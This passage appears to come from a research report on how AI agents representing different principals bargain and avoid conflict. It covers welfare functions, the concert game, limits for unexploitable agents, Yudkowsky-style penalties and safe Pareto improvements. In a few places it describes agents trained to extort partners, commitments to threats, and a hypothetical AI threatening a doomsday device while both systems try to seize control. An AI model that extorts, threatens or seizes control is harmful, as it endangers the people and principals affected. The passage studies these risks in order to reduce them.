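| Player 1 accepts inequity-averse only | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 accepts both | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both agents accept both functions, they always meet, and their expected payoffs are (3, 1.5). Each player gets three quarters of its best possible payoff, which in one sense makes this the most balanced result in the table. But it is not an equilibrium, because player 1 could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by announcing only the utilitarian function, and player 2 could raise its payoff from 1.5 to 2 by announcing only the inequity-averse one.

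Four of the cells are equilibria. Two have payoffs of (4, 1) and two have payoffs of (2, 2). In each equilibrium, one player gets its favourite concert because the other accepts it. The principals therefore face the original dispute again when they decide what their agents should announce.

The protocol still makes the dispute less damaging. Accepting both functions is always at least as good for a player as accepting only its partner's favourite, so each player's sensible options are to insist on its own favourite or to accept both. This is a version of Chicken, in which the worst outcome occurs only if both insist. A player does better to accept both if it thinks the chance that its partner will insist is more than one in three.

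If each player insists with probability one third, neither can gain by changing its plan. The players then meet on eight evenings in nine, with expected payoffs of about (2.67, 1.33). In the corresponding equilibrium of the original concert game, they meet on four evenings in nine, and each expects half as much.

In their later paper, Stastny and colleagues go further and claim that neither player loses if one agent replaces a single welfare function with a set that includes it. In the table, this is true when the partner accepts only one function. But if player 2 already accepts both and player 1 switches from accepting only the utilitarian function to accepting both, player 1's payoff falls from 4 to 3. Flexibility helps most when few other agents are flexible, so a principal who expects to meet flexible agents has little reason to make its own agent flexible.

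A third function can make (3, 1.5) stable. Suppose player 1 accepts the utilitarian and Nash functions, and player 2 accepts the inequity-averse and Nash functions. Only the Nash function is acceptable to both, so they divide their evenings equally between the concerts, provided they alternate in step. If either player drops the Nash function and insists on its other one, the sets no longer overlap and that player gets nothing. Neither can gain from any other announcement, so this is an equilibrium.

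In this case each agent will compromise but will not accept its partner's favourite function. This protects both from a stubborn partner, but player 1 gets nothing when it meets an agent that accepts only the inequity-averse function, whereas a fully flexible player 1 would get 2.

In their draft, Stastny and colleagues identify two further weaknesses in the protocol. The players may want different odds for the random draw, which is another bargaining problem. A random choice between efficient outcomes can also be inefficient. Suppose a third concert were worth (3.2, 1.7). The utilitarian function would still select Bach and the egalitarian function Stravinsky, so a draw between them would still give an expected (3, 1.5), although both players would prefer the third concert. Stastny and colleagues suggest that several rounds of offers and counteroffers might work better than a single announcement.

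### Scores in the asymmetric Coin Game

Stastny and colleagues also tested the switching algorithm in their asymmetric Coin Game, where agents can mistake disagreement for defection. The table shows normalised scores for agents from separate training runs. As before, a score of 1 means the outcome is the best possible under at least one of the two functions. Agents A and B have different roles in the game, but the paper does not state which of them the Cooperation coin favours.

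| | B utilitarian | B inequity-averse | B has both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| A inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A has both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worse of the two mixed arrangements scored 0.12. B is probably the less favoured player in it, because a utilitarian A would then punish an inequity-averse B for taking extra coins.

In the bad arrangement, letting A accept both welfare functions nearly eliminates the failure, raising the score from 0.12 to 0.91. Letting B accept both raises it only to 0.69. If A is the agent that punishes, making A flexible removes the punishment directly. A flexible B has to find out what A wants, and A may punish it in the meantime.

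The same difficulty could explain why flexibility sometimes lowers the score. Two utilitarian agents score 0.82, but the score falls to 0.69 when B accepts both functions. B may start with the inequity-averse function and provoke a partner it could have cooperated with from the beginning. In the arrangement that scored 0.92, making A flexible lowers the score to 0.85. The table gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be noise.

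These scores cannot be used to detect exploitation. An outcome that is ideal under the inequity-averse function scores 1, even if the utilitarian agent's principal gets much less than it wanted. A score of 0.91 therefore means that the two agents found a good outcome by some standard in the set, but it doesn't indicate whose standard that was.

### When flexibility invites pressure

In the concert game, if player 1 accepts both welfare functions and player 2 accepts only the inequity-averse one, they end up at Stravinsky, where player 1 gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get at Bach. Stastny and colleagues call this a trade-off between exploitability and robustness. A policy is more robust if it cooperates with a wider range of partners, and exploitable if an inflexible partner can use this flexibility to take a larger share.

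An agent doesn't need an explicit list of welfare functions to have this weakness. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that learned to infer, during a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, what kind of partner they had. Half of each agent's games were against another learning agent. The rest were against simple programs, each with its own randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each possible result of the previous round. No agent knew in advance which kind of partner it had.

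To see how adaptation affects bargaining power, the researchers took an agent that had learned to adapt to the simple programs, stopped its learning and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the old one. It rewarded cooperation just enough to keep the old agent cooperating, and took the larger share of the points.

The researchers then trained two such extorters against each other, and they learned to cooperate. Each pushed the other to cooperate more, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma both pushes lead to mutual cooperation. In the concert game, player 1 would push towards Bach and player 2 towards Stravinsky, so they could just as easily deadlock. Weis and colleagues did not test a bargaining problem. Their extorters also kept learning together, which agents from separate companies usually cannot do after release.

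People may apply similar pressure. Qian and colleagues found that language models tend to propose trades that are generous to their partners, and suggest that people who recognise this tendency may rationally begin to bargain more aggressively. They also suggest that repeated dealings with agents built to extract as much as possible could weaken people's norms of fairness. Their experiment could not test either idea because it never had people bargain with language models.

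### The most that unexploitable agents can get

Some of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose two pairs of policies are both equilibria, one maximising a welfare function w and the other maximising a different one, v. Player 1 uses its policy from the w pair, and player 2 uses its policy from the v pair. Write V₁(w) for what player 1 gets when both players use the w pair, and similarly for the other combinations.

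When the two agents meet, player 2 is using its half of the v pair. Because that pair is an equilibrium, player 1 cannot do better against this policy than by using the other half, which would give it V₁(v). Likewise, player 2 cannot do better against player 1's policy than V₂(w). Therefore

player 1's payoff ≤ V₁(v)

player 2's payoff ≤ V₂(w)

Each player gets at most what it would get under its partner's plan. If player 1 is utilitarian and player 2 is egalitarian, player 1 gets at most 2, its payoff from always going to Stravinsky, and player 2 gets at most 1, its payoff from always going to Bach.

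The resulting limit, (2, 1), is poor, since both players would be better off with (3, 1.5). The players would get (2, 1) if they spent a third of their evenings together at Bach, a third together at Stravinsky and a third apart. Stastny and colleagues note that the limit applies even if the agents can send each other reliable messages, although a shared way of coordinating might help them reach it.

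To exceed the limit, at least one agent must have a policy that is no longer part of such an equilibrium. For example, a utilitarian player 1 could go to Stravinsky as soon as player 2 insists, which would give the pair almost (2, 2). But any player 2 that knew this would insist, even one that would otherwise have gone to Bach, because insisting would give it nearly 2 instead of 1. An agent can avoid creating this incentive only by giving way so slowly or so rarely that its partner does not gain by insisting.

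### Where giving way costs nothing

Stastny and colleagues state a stronger limit than the one derived above. They write that each player's payoff is at most the smaller of what it would get under the two plans:

player i's payoff ≤ min(Vᵢ(w), Vᵢ(v))

When each agent holds the function that favours its own side, both limits allow payoffs of at most 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. If player 1 is instead egalitarian and player 2 utilitarian, so that each holds the function that favours the other, the equilibrium argument allows up to 4 for player 1 and 2 for player 2, while the stronger limit would still allow only 2 and 1.

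A simple policy breaks the stronger limit. The egalitarian player 1 starts at Stravinsky and changes permanently to Bach if player 2 ever goes there. This policy forms an egalitarian equilibrium with a player 2 that always goes to Stravinsky, and both players get 2 every evening. Player 2 has no reason to try Bach, since the players would miss each other for an evening and player 2 would then get 1 instead of 2. Player 1 has no reason to leave Stravinsky while player 2 is there.

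If this player 1 is paired with a utilitarian player 2 that always goes to Bach, they miss each other once and then meet at Bach every evening. Player 1 then earns 4 per evening, twice what the stronger claim allows. Even if each evening counts for only 96% as much as the one before, as in the experiments, the missed evening lowers player 1's average only to 3.84. The stronger claim fails because an equilibrium limits what a player can gain by changing its own policy, but not what it can gain when its partner changes.

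In practice, the error makes flexibility look risky when it is not. An agent takes a risk by giving way only if its principal would get a lower payoff under the partner's function than under the agent's own. An egalitarian player 1 can offer to switch to Bach immediately, because its principal does better there. The table of announcements shows the same result, since player 1 never does worse by adding the utilitarian function to the inequity-averse one.

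A developer can therefore let its agent switch freely to welfare functions that benefit its principal, and needs to worry about exploitation only when a switch would make its principal worse off. If both agents switch this freely, they may swap concerts and miss each other again, so they still need a random draw to decide where to meet.

The harmful disagreements are those in which each agent's welfare function favours its own side. Principals who choose functions out of self-interest will cause these disagreements more often than impartial principals will, so agents that can switch functions are riskier to deploy when their principals are self-interested.

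### How unforgiving agents lock each other in

Agents can end up far below the upper limit of (2, 1). Stastny and colleagues prove a theorem on mutual punishment that gives conditions under which this happens permanently. The agents must repeat the same one-round game, and each welfare function must have a best plan that involves no randomness. Each agent must also get more from the plan it prefers than the lowest payoff its partner can force on it.

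Under these conditions, some policies that maximise the two functions in self-play lead to permanent mutual punishment in cross-play. In the concert game, player 1 punishes by always going to Bach and player 2 by always going to Stravinsky, so they never meet again.

The theorem shows only that such policies exist, not that every policy trained on these functions behaves this way. Suppose player 1 is egalitarian, and player 2 is utilitarian and punishes for ever. They go to different concerts on the first evening, so player 2 goes to Stravinsky every evening afterwards as a punishment. Player 1 then earns nothing if it also punishes for ever, by going to Bach every evening, but earns 2 an evening if it keeps going to Stravinsky. Both versions of player 1 do equally well in self-play, because neither ever has to react to a deviation by its training partner. A developer can tell them apart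 only by testing them against partners that follow a different plan.

Switching prevents this kind of feud when the partner's behaviour fits another function in the agent's set, because the agent then draws again instead of punishing. It does not prevent the feud when the two agents' sets share no functions.

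## Accepting unfair deals only at a cost to the other side

An agent that gives way easily invites partners to insist on their own standard of fairness, but if it never gives way, it gets nothing from anyone who disagrees with it. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed that an agent may accept a deal it considers unfair, but only if its partner also gets less than it would have got from one the agent considers fair.

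Yudkowsky's example is a Prisoner's Dilemma played four times. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The players can read each other's source code, which lets them make binding agreements. If they always cooperate, they get (12, 12), which player 1 considers fair. If they reach no agreement, they always defect and get (8, 8).

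Suppose player 2 will cooperate in only three rounds but wants player 1 to cooperate in all four. The payoffs would be (9, 14). Player 1 would gain one point over no agreement, but Yudkowsky argues that it should refuse, because any partner who could see that it accepts such deals would never offer it anything better.

Now suppose player 2 sincerely thinks that (11, 13) is fair. If player 1 agreed to that, other partners could gain a point by claiming to think the same. But player 1 can safely accept (10, 11). Player 2 then gets 11, when it could have had 12 by accepting player 1's standard, so its claim has earned it nothing. Player 2 can accept the deal for the same reason, because player 1 gets less than the 11 that player 2 considers fair. Both are still better off than at (8, 8). (The numbers are only illustrative. In this game, player 2 can get at most about 12.7 when player 1 gets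 11.)

To apply the rule, an agent (player 1) can prepare a descending list of deals it would accept, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). Each step down lowers player 1's payoff by two points and player 2's by one. Player 2 prepares a list that starts from its own ideal, and the two look for a deal that both lists allow. The more player 2 demands, the further down player 1's list they must go, and the less player 2 gets. Player 2 therefore does best against this list by agreeing to (100, 100). This works only if player 1 does not make its list more lenient for partners with extreme views, since that would reward them for having such views.

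### Refusing at random

An agent can also remove the reward for unfair demands by sometimes refusing them. Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, takes this approach from a work of fiction by Yudkowsky. One player proposes how to divide 10 units, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Both consider 5 each fair, but the proposer offers 4 and keeps 6. If the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, the proposer expects slightly less than 5, so it would have done better to offer an even split. The responder expects about 3.3, compared with nothing if it always refused.

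In general, the responder accepts with a probability just under

(f − d) / (x − d)

where x is what the proposer would get from its own proposal, f is what it would get from a fair deal and d is what it gets if there is no deal. An offer of 1 leaves the proposer with 9, so the responder accepts it slightly less than 5/9 of the time. A simpler rule is to accept with a probability equal to the share offered. It also makes an even split the proposer's best offer, but the responder would then refuse an offer of 4 in 60% of cases and even a fair offer in half of them.

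The formula assumes that the proposer makes only one offer. Suppose it can instead offer 1 first, which the responder accepts about 56% of the time, and make a fair offer of 5 if refused. The proposer then expects about 7.2 units and the responder about 2.8. One remedy suggested in the discussion of Samin's essay is to refuse every early offer and use the lottery only for the proposer's final one. But a proposer may have an honest reason to improve its offer later, such as learning that its alternatives are worse than it thought, and the responder can't always tell this from a bargaining tactic.

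### What the other player thinks you deserve

Yudkowsky's lists waste some value even when both players are sincere. In a comment on his post, Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful method, in which each player names an efficient outcome it considers fair and receives the payoff that the other's outcome would give it. If player 1 names (12, 12) and player 2 names (11, 13), player 1 gets 11 and player 2 gets 12. Both do better than at (10, 11), and neither can raise its own payoff by naming a different outcome.

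The table shows the results of both methods in the asymmetric concert game, where meeting at Bach is worth (4, 1) and meeting at Stravinsky is worth (2, 2). The results for Yudkowsky's method are based on each agent taking 0.1 points from its partner for every point its own payoff falls short of its ideal. The "Rigid plans" column repeats the earlier results for agents that never adjust to each other.

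| Player 1 and player 2 | Rigid plans | Yudkowsky | Armstrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian and Nash | 2, 0.5 | 2.94, 0.89 | 3, 1 |
| Nash and egalitarian | 1, 1 | 1.94, 1.39 | 2, 1.5 |
| Utilitarian and egalitarian | 0, 0 | 1.88, 0.79 | 2, 1 |

When player 1 is utilitarian and player 2 is egalitarian, Armstrong's method gives (2, 1), which the previous section identified as the upper limit for unexploitable agents. Yudkowsky's method gives an outcome slightly below that limit.

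Random refusal does worse here. If player 1 proposes Bach every evening, player 2 accepts just under half the time, because player 1 would get 4 and player 2 thinks player 1 deserves only 2. Player 1 then expects about 2 and player 2 about 0.5. If player 2 proposes Stravinsky instead, player 1 also accepts just under half the time, and each expects about 1.

The main objection to Armstrong's method is that it lets a player harm the other without lowering its own payoff. Suppose player 1 is utilitarian and player 2 believes in the Nash function but pretends to be egalitarian. Under Armstrong's method, player 1's payoff falls from 3 to 2 while player 2's stays at 1. Player 2 is therefore indifferent between lying and being honest. A slightly spiteful agent would lie, and any agent could threaten to lie to win some other concession. Under Yudkowsky's method, the same lie lowers player 2's payoff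 by about 0.11 points.

A smaller penalty wastes less when the disagreement is honest, but it also deters lying less. If the penalty is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the utilitarian and egalitarian agents get (1.99, 0.98), which is almost Armstrong's result. If it is above about 0.37, their lists have no deal in common and they get nothing. Yudkowsky points out in the discussion that some agents in a population may accept unfair deals, which gives others a reason to skew their demands. In the example above, player 2 gains 0.5 by claiming to be egalitarian if player 1 accepts whatever it is told is fair. Lying raises player 2's expected payoff if more than about 17% of partners are like this when the penalty is 0.1, or more than about 2% when it is 0.01.

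Neither method is needed when each agent's function favours the other side, because the agents then lose nothing by giving way. For an egalitarian player 1 and a utilitarian player 2, Armstrong's method would give (4, 2), which is unattainable.

### Fair sets

*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) developed the idea into a formal procedure for any number of players. An outcome assigns each player a strategy, which may be randomized. Each player has a fair set, which contains the outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited, including those in which it may be exploiting others. The procedure finds the outcomes in every player's fair set and chooses one that is efficient among them.

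The fair sets might have nothing in common, for instance if two players each insist on getting everything. Garrabrant rules this out with a condition on each fair set. For player i, there must be a function gᵢ that takes any outcome x and returns a set of strategies for player i, such that

x is in player i's fair set exactly when xᵢ is in gᵢ(x)

where xᵢ is player i's own strategy in x. The set gᵢ(x) must never be empty, and it must include every mixture of the strategies in it. The function must also have a closed graph, which roughly means that a strategy cannot suddenly become unacceptable at the limit of a series of outcomes where it was acceptable.

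Whatever the others do, each player must have some way to avoid being exploited, as judged by its own standard. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one outcome is in every fair set. The set of such outcomes is closed and bounded, so it contains some that are best for player 1. From those, the procedure can select the best for player 2, and so on, which yields an efficient choice.

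One of Garrabrant's examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other 2, so full cooperation pays 1 each. Each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. That would give it 1.1 points and the other 0.8. For every point by which it falls short of 1.1, it wants the other to lose 0.1. Player 1 therefore accepts payoffs (u₁, u₂) only if

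u₂ ≤ 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − u₁)

and player 2 applies the same test with the roles reversed. The best outcome that passes both tests gives each player about 0.77, with each cooperating about 77% of the time. Two fairly small demands for special treatment have cost both players almost a quarter of what they could have had.

The guarantee does not ensure a unique outcome. In another example, player 2 considers an outcome fair whenever it cooperates, and player 1 considers it fair whenever player 2 cooperates at least as often as player 1 does. Every outcome in which player 2 always cooperates is then acceptable to both, even if player 1 always defects. These outcomes are all efficient, and Garrabrant's procedure picks one arbitrarily.

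The concert game has the same problem. Suppose the utilitarian player 1 accepts any outcome that gives player 2 at most 1, and the egalitarian player 2 accepts any that gives player 1 at most 2. These fair sets meet Garrabrant's condition. But reaching (2, 1) in a single evening requires a shared signal, and the players in this model randomise independently. They can reach about (1.33, 1) or (2, 0.67), but neither is better for both players, so they would have to bargain again to choose between them.

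### What an agent needs to know

All these methods assume the agent already has a fair point. Yudkowsky calls it a "magical" solution and leaves open how to find it. Any of the four welfare functions could supply one, as could the ROSE value, a later proposal designed to resist threats. If an agent's idea of fairness were badly wrong, it would keep penalising reasonable partners. In the discussion of Samin's essay, one participant asks whether an agent should revise its standard if others often refuse its offers. Doing so could save many deals, but would again let stubborn partners move the standard in their favour.

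Once an agent has a fair point, it only needs to check whether its partner's payoff is lower than it would have been at that point. This check doesn't depend on the units or require the agent to compare its own gains with its partner's. The agent makes that comparison earlier, when it chooses the fair point. In the concert game, tripling player 2's payoffs moves a utilitarian agent's fair point from Bach to Stravinsky, so two utilitarian agents that use different units can still penalise each other.

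The agent also has to know what else its partner could do. Yudkowsky gives the example of a seller who responds to an unfairly low price by agreeing to sell only half as many paperclips, so that the buyer does worse than it would in a fair deal. But if a second seller makes the buyer the same offer, the buyer gets all the paperclips it wanted at the low price, and both sellers have rewarded it for bargaining unfairly.

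The rule can deter unfair demands only if partners know it before they choose what to demand. Yudkowsky's players can read each other's code, but companies often keep their agents' workings secret. If player 1 stays away from Stravinsky on some evenings as a penalty, player 2 may think player 1 is malfunctioning or following a fixed plan. *To Boldly Code* describes a case closer to that of two independent companies, in which Alice and Bob write negotiating programs without consulting each other. Before Bob's program honours a joint plan, it checks that Alice's program has disclosed everything relevant and will do its part. It also checks that the plan is fair by a criterion Bob chose without knowing Alice's. Alice's and Bob's criteria may still conflict, even though their programs can verify each other's promises.

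With more than two players, it is less clear who should lose out when a deal is unfair. A deal might leave one partner worse off than a fair deal would and another better off, and Yudkowsky's rule does not cover this case. One reader of the post suggested that if two players disagree, each could get what the other thinks it deserves, and a third could take whatever value would otherwise go to waste. This would restore efficiency, but only if neither of the first two could secretly arrange to share the third player's gains.

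### Partners that have already committed

The incentives work only on partners that can still change their demands. Penalising an agent trained to go to Stravinsky every evening won't change where it goes, though it might influence the agent's principal, who could train the next version differently. Samin argues that an agent should treat such a partner like any other, because partners would otherwise gain by making themselves unable to respond. Critics reply that a driver should obviously swerve to avoid a falling boulder, and that this gives others a reason to disguise themselves as boulders. Samin answers that it depends on whether swerving leads anyone to send more boulders, which an agent may have no way to find out when it meets a stranger's software.

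A deeper objection is that the partner may have committed to its demands before learning the agent's policy. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) considers the advice to demand a fair share and refuse unfair demands in proportion to their unfairness. This prevents conflict if nearly everyone follows it, or if partners choose their demands in response to it. But an agent that follows the advice avoids adjusting its demands to its partner's so that the partner cannot exploit it, and the partner has the same reason not to adjust.

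DiGiovanni also explains why an agent might refuse to use Yudkowsky's descending lists. Suppose one AI, Clippy, is confident that another, Friendly, would back down in an ordinary confrontation. If both agree to use lists, a clash becomes less harmful, so Friendly may demand more than it otherwise would. Clippy therefore prefers not to use them. Friendly could promise not to raise its demands, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded in a confrontation without lists, which never occurred.

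The dispute resumed in 2026, when a defender of random refusal argued that capable agents would solve the problem this way without special research on bargaining, since no rational agent would commit to a threat against someone known to use the policy. The reply was that an agent can reasonably commit to a threat if it expects a different policy, even if the commitment turns out to be irrational against the policy it actually meets.

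The concert game shows how this can happen, and how a lenient policy can make it more likely. Suppose player 2 can accept Bach, which is worth 1 to it, or commit to Stravinsky before it knows player 1's policy. It thinks there is a probability q that player 1 will always give way. If the only alternative is that player 1 always refuses, committing is worthwhile when q is above one half. If the alternative is that player 1 gives way 45% of the time, player 2 expects 0.9 even when it is wrong, so committing is worthwhile when

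2q + 0.9 × (1 − q) > 1

which holds whenever q is above about 9%. Random refusal does reduce the damage if player 2 has misjudged player 1, since both then expect 0.9 instead of nothing. But it also means that player 2 needs much less confidence to take the gamble.

Player 2 could avoid the mistake by looking at player 1's program before committing. But as DiGiovanni explains in *Taboo “equilibrium”*, player 1's program could demand more from anyone who looked first, on the assumption that a partner who looks is planning to adapt. The same problem arises if player 2 commits to a program that lowers its demands whenever they conflict with player 1's. Player 2 may therefore prefer to commit without looking, even at the risk of a clash.

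A defender of the policy could answer that rational agents should predict each other well enough to avoid such errors. DiGiovanni doubts this, because an agent's behavior in minor, well-regulated dealings may be a poor guide to its behavior in a major confrontation. Agents may also reason in different but sensible ways, so that each can predict only those that reason similarly. Agents built on the same language model might be similar enough to predict each other, but companies that use different models could not rely on this. DiGiovanni does not claim that conflict is inevitable, and writes in the 2023 essay that capable agents will probably avoid the worst conflicts.

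If two agents make incompatible commitments, the result depends on what those commitments require. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes agents that lock in their demands and, if the demands conflict, turn to their outside options, which may include fighting. A reader of that essay asked whether two agents that each demand 51% of a resource must lose everything, and proposed graded penalties instead. Each agent would leave the other at most 49%, minus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share fell below 51%. Both would then get 47%, so only 6% of the resource would be lost. But both agents would have to build in the graded penalties before they clashed, just as both would have to prepare in advance for renegotiation.

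## Limiting the damage without agreeing on fairness

Unlike graded penalties and random refusals, a safe Pareto improvement doesn't start from an agent's own idea of a fair deal. It is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Here, the agents make the same demands they would have made anyway and change only what happens when those demands clash.

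*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduces the idea with an example in which two countries both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament lets an expert commission decide whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so by default both commissions send armies. If both also demand the desert, the countries go to war.

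The parliaments can improve on this without predicting what the commissions will do. Provided the other does the same, each parliament tells its commission to leave the army at home but to act as if demands from both sides would still lead to war.

| Commissions' choices | Payoffs by default | Payoffs under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only country 1 demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
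| Only country 2 demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The instruction to treat a double demand as war is essential. If the commissions used the true payoffs in the last column, each would do better by demanding the desert, whatever the other did. They would always end up with (1, 1), and a country that would otherwise have got the desert unopposed would lose a point. Under the actual instructions, a double demand looks as bad to the commissions as before, so they have no reason to demand the desert more often.

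Let Γ be the original game, Γˢ the game that the commissions play under the new instructions, and Π the outcome they reach in each. With payoffs u measured by the countries' true interests, Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement if

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) for every player, with certainty

This requires two assumptions about the commissions. First, they never choose an action that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other side does, and removing such actions does not change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the units of the payoffs.

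The parliaments never have to decide who deserves the desert. Agreeing on a particular outcome would be harder, even if they could make any binding agreement. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) notes in its abstract that players may disagree about what would have happened by default, and may hide their beliefs to gain an advantage. In the asymmetric concert game, (3, 1.5) is better for both players than missing each other. But a player 1 who expects player 2 to give way expects almost 4, and would reject an agreement to split the evenings. If the players change only what happens when they would have missed each other, player 1 still gets 4 whenever player 2 gives way.

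### Renegotiation programs

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the principals cannot estimate how their representatives will play. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, consider players who use such estimates, which may be wrong, to maximise their expected payoffs. Each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action.

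Reading each other's code does not by itself prevent a clash, because each player may submit an uncompromising program, expecting the other's to give way.

A renegotiation program adds a second stage to whatever program the player would otherwise have submitted, which becomes its default. It works as follows.

1. It checks whether the partner's program can also renegotiate. If not, it runs its default program.
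2. If so, it works out what would happen if the two default programs played each other.
3. It looks up its proposed replacement for that outcome, which must be at least as good for both players, and compares it with the partner's proposal.
4. If the proposals match, it plays its part in the new outcome. If they differ, it acts as its default program would have acted against the partner's default.

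Suppose that in the concert game one player's default is always to go to Bach and the other's is always to go to Stravinsky, so their payoffs would be (0, 0). If both programs propose replacing these defaults with a shared coin toss, the expected payoffs are (3, 1.5).

The replacement only has to be better than the clash. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, imagines two AI systems negotiating over which values to give a successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs make the same demands, but if these clash, both systems try to seize control without using the device, which is less bad for both.

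DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a player never expects to do worse by adding the second stage. If the partner's program cannot renegotiate, or proposes something different, the player gets what its default program would have got. If the proposals match, the player gets at least as much. The player must be certain that partners will not punish its willingness to renegotiate, meaning that a program that reaches no new agreement with it will treat it exactly as it would have treated its default program. The players must also choose to renegotiate when they expect to do equally well either way.

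### The lowest payoff in any efficient outcome

Renegotiation can recreate the original dispute, because the two proposals have to match. If player 1 proposes to replace every missed meeting with (4, 1) and player 2 proposes (2, 2), they still get nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the problem of selecting among safe Pareto improvements.

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem by letting each program announce a set of acceptable replacement outcomes. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. The players have to use the same rule, but they have no reason to fight over which one, because any result they could reach under one rule they could also reach under another by announcing different sets.

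Each player's set must be able to depend on the partner's program. Suppose player 2's set overlaps with player 1's only at (3, 0.8). If player 1 also accepted (2, 1) from everyone, the rule might choose that outcome, and player 1 would get 2 instead of 3. Player 1 can avoid this by accepting (2, 1) only from partners with whom it would otherwise get 2 or less.

With this flexibility, each player can secure the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the concert game, the efficient outcomes run from (4, 1) to (2, 2), so player 1's lowest is 2 and player 2's is 1. After a clash at (0, 0), the players add these outcomes to their sets:

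- Player 1 adds every outcome in which player 2 gets exactly 1 and player 1 gets between 2 and 4.
- Player 2 adds every outcome in which player 1 gets exactly 2 and player 2 gets between 1 and 2.

The only outcome on both lists is (2, 1), which is also the limit for unexploitable agents and the result of Armstrong's method. The players can reach it by using a shared random signal to choose, with equal probability, among meeting at Bach, meeting at Stravinsky and staying apart.

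Making the offer should be safe because each player gets exactly what it would have got by giving way completely. Player 2 can get at most 1 from player 1's additions, and it could have had 1 by going to Bach, so the offer does not reward it for insisting on Stravinsky.

The theorem states that players who maximise their expected payoffs will be willing to add these outcomes, and that if both do so, each gets at least its lowest efficient payoff. It assumes that:

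- each player is certain that programs that do not renegotiate will not punish those that do
- each player is certain that its partner will not respond to the added outcomes by withdrawing any of its own offers
- adding outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the one the rule would have chosen does not lead the rule to a worse result for either
- players include extra outcomes in their sets when doing so does not change their expected payoff.

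The guaranteed minimum does not depend on which welfare functions conflict. A Nash agent paired with a utilitarian or egalitarian agent is guaranteed the same (2, 1), although they disagree less than a utilitarian and an egalitarian do.

DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that no higher payoffs can be guaranteed, even if the players renegotiate for many rounds and both gain in every round. Suppose player 1 believes player 2 will probably end up conceding almost everything. Player 1 then does best to raise its offers by tiny amounts and wait. If player 2 believes the same about player 1, they finish the last round barely above (2, 1). Both would much prefer (3, 1.5), so a lot of value can still be lost.

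Surrogate goals limit the damage from threats in a similar way. For example, a principal could make its agent care about a worthless file, and concede as much to protect the file as to protect the principal's property. If deleting the file is slightly easier than damaging the property, anyone who wants to extract a concession will threaten the file instead. The principal then loses nothing of value if the agent refuses and the other side carries out the threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to Caspar Oesterheld's unpublished work in 2016 and the name to a 2017 blog post by Tobias Baumann.

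### Demanding more when failure is cheap

Agents may make higher demands if they expect renegotiation to reduce the harm from a clash. This resembles what economists call moral hazard, in which people insured against a loss may take less care to avoid it.

The concert game shows how strong this effect can be. Without renegotiation, a self-interested player 1 should commit to Bach only if it thinks the chance that player 2 has committed to Stravinsky is below two thirds. If renegotiation turns every missed meeting into (2, 1), player 1 gets 4 or 2 from committing to Bach and always gets 2 from committing to Stravinsky, so it risks nothing by committing to Bach. Player 2 likewise risks nothing by committing to Stravinsky. Both will therefore commit to their own favorite and get (2, 1) every time.

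That is still better for both than the (1.33, 0.67) they would expect in the mixed equilibrium. But if player 2 would have given way without renegotiation, player 1's payoff falls from 4 to 2. A safe improvement is guaranteed only relative to what the same demands would have produced without renegotiation, so the guarantee does not cover losses that arise because the demands have changed.

In an agenda that the Center published in April 2026, DiGiovanni proposes two conditions that could prevent this. One is participation independence, which means that an agent makes the same demands whether or not its partner takes part in the safe improvement. Player 1 then loses no bargaining power by taking part, because player 2 would have insisted just as hard if player 1 had refused. This condition holds automatically when players submit their programs independently and at the same time, since neither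 can react to the other's choice.

However, player 2 may still insist on Stravinsky because it *expects* player 1 to renegotiate. Foreknowledge independence rules this out by requiring an agent to make the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that its partner would not take part. In DiGiovanni's example, an agent demands 60% of a resource whether or not its partner takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the partner would not. This agent satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence.

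The difference matters when a player wrongly expects renegotiation. If player 2 insists on Stravinsky because it expects to renegotiate, but player 1 insists on Bach and its program cannot renegotiate, both get nothing. Player 2 might have accepted Bach if it had not expected renegotiation. Foreknowledge independence would prevent the safeguard from causing such clashes. DiGiovanni is less sure that partners would require foreknowledge independence before agreeing to a safe improvement, and lists this as an open question.

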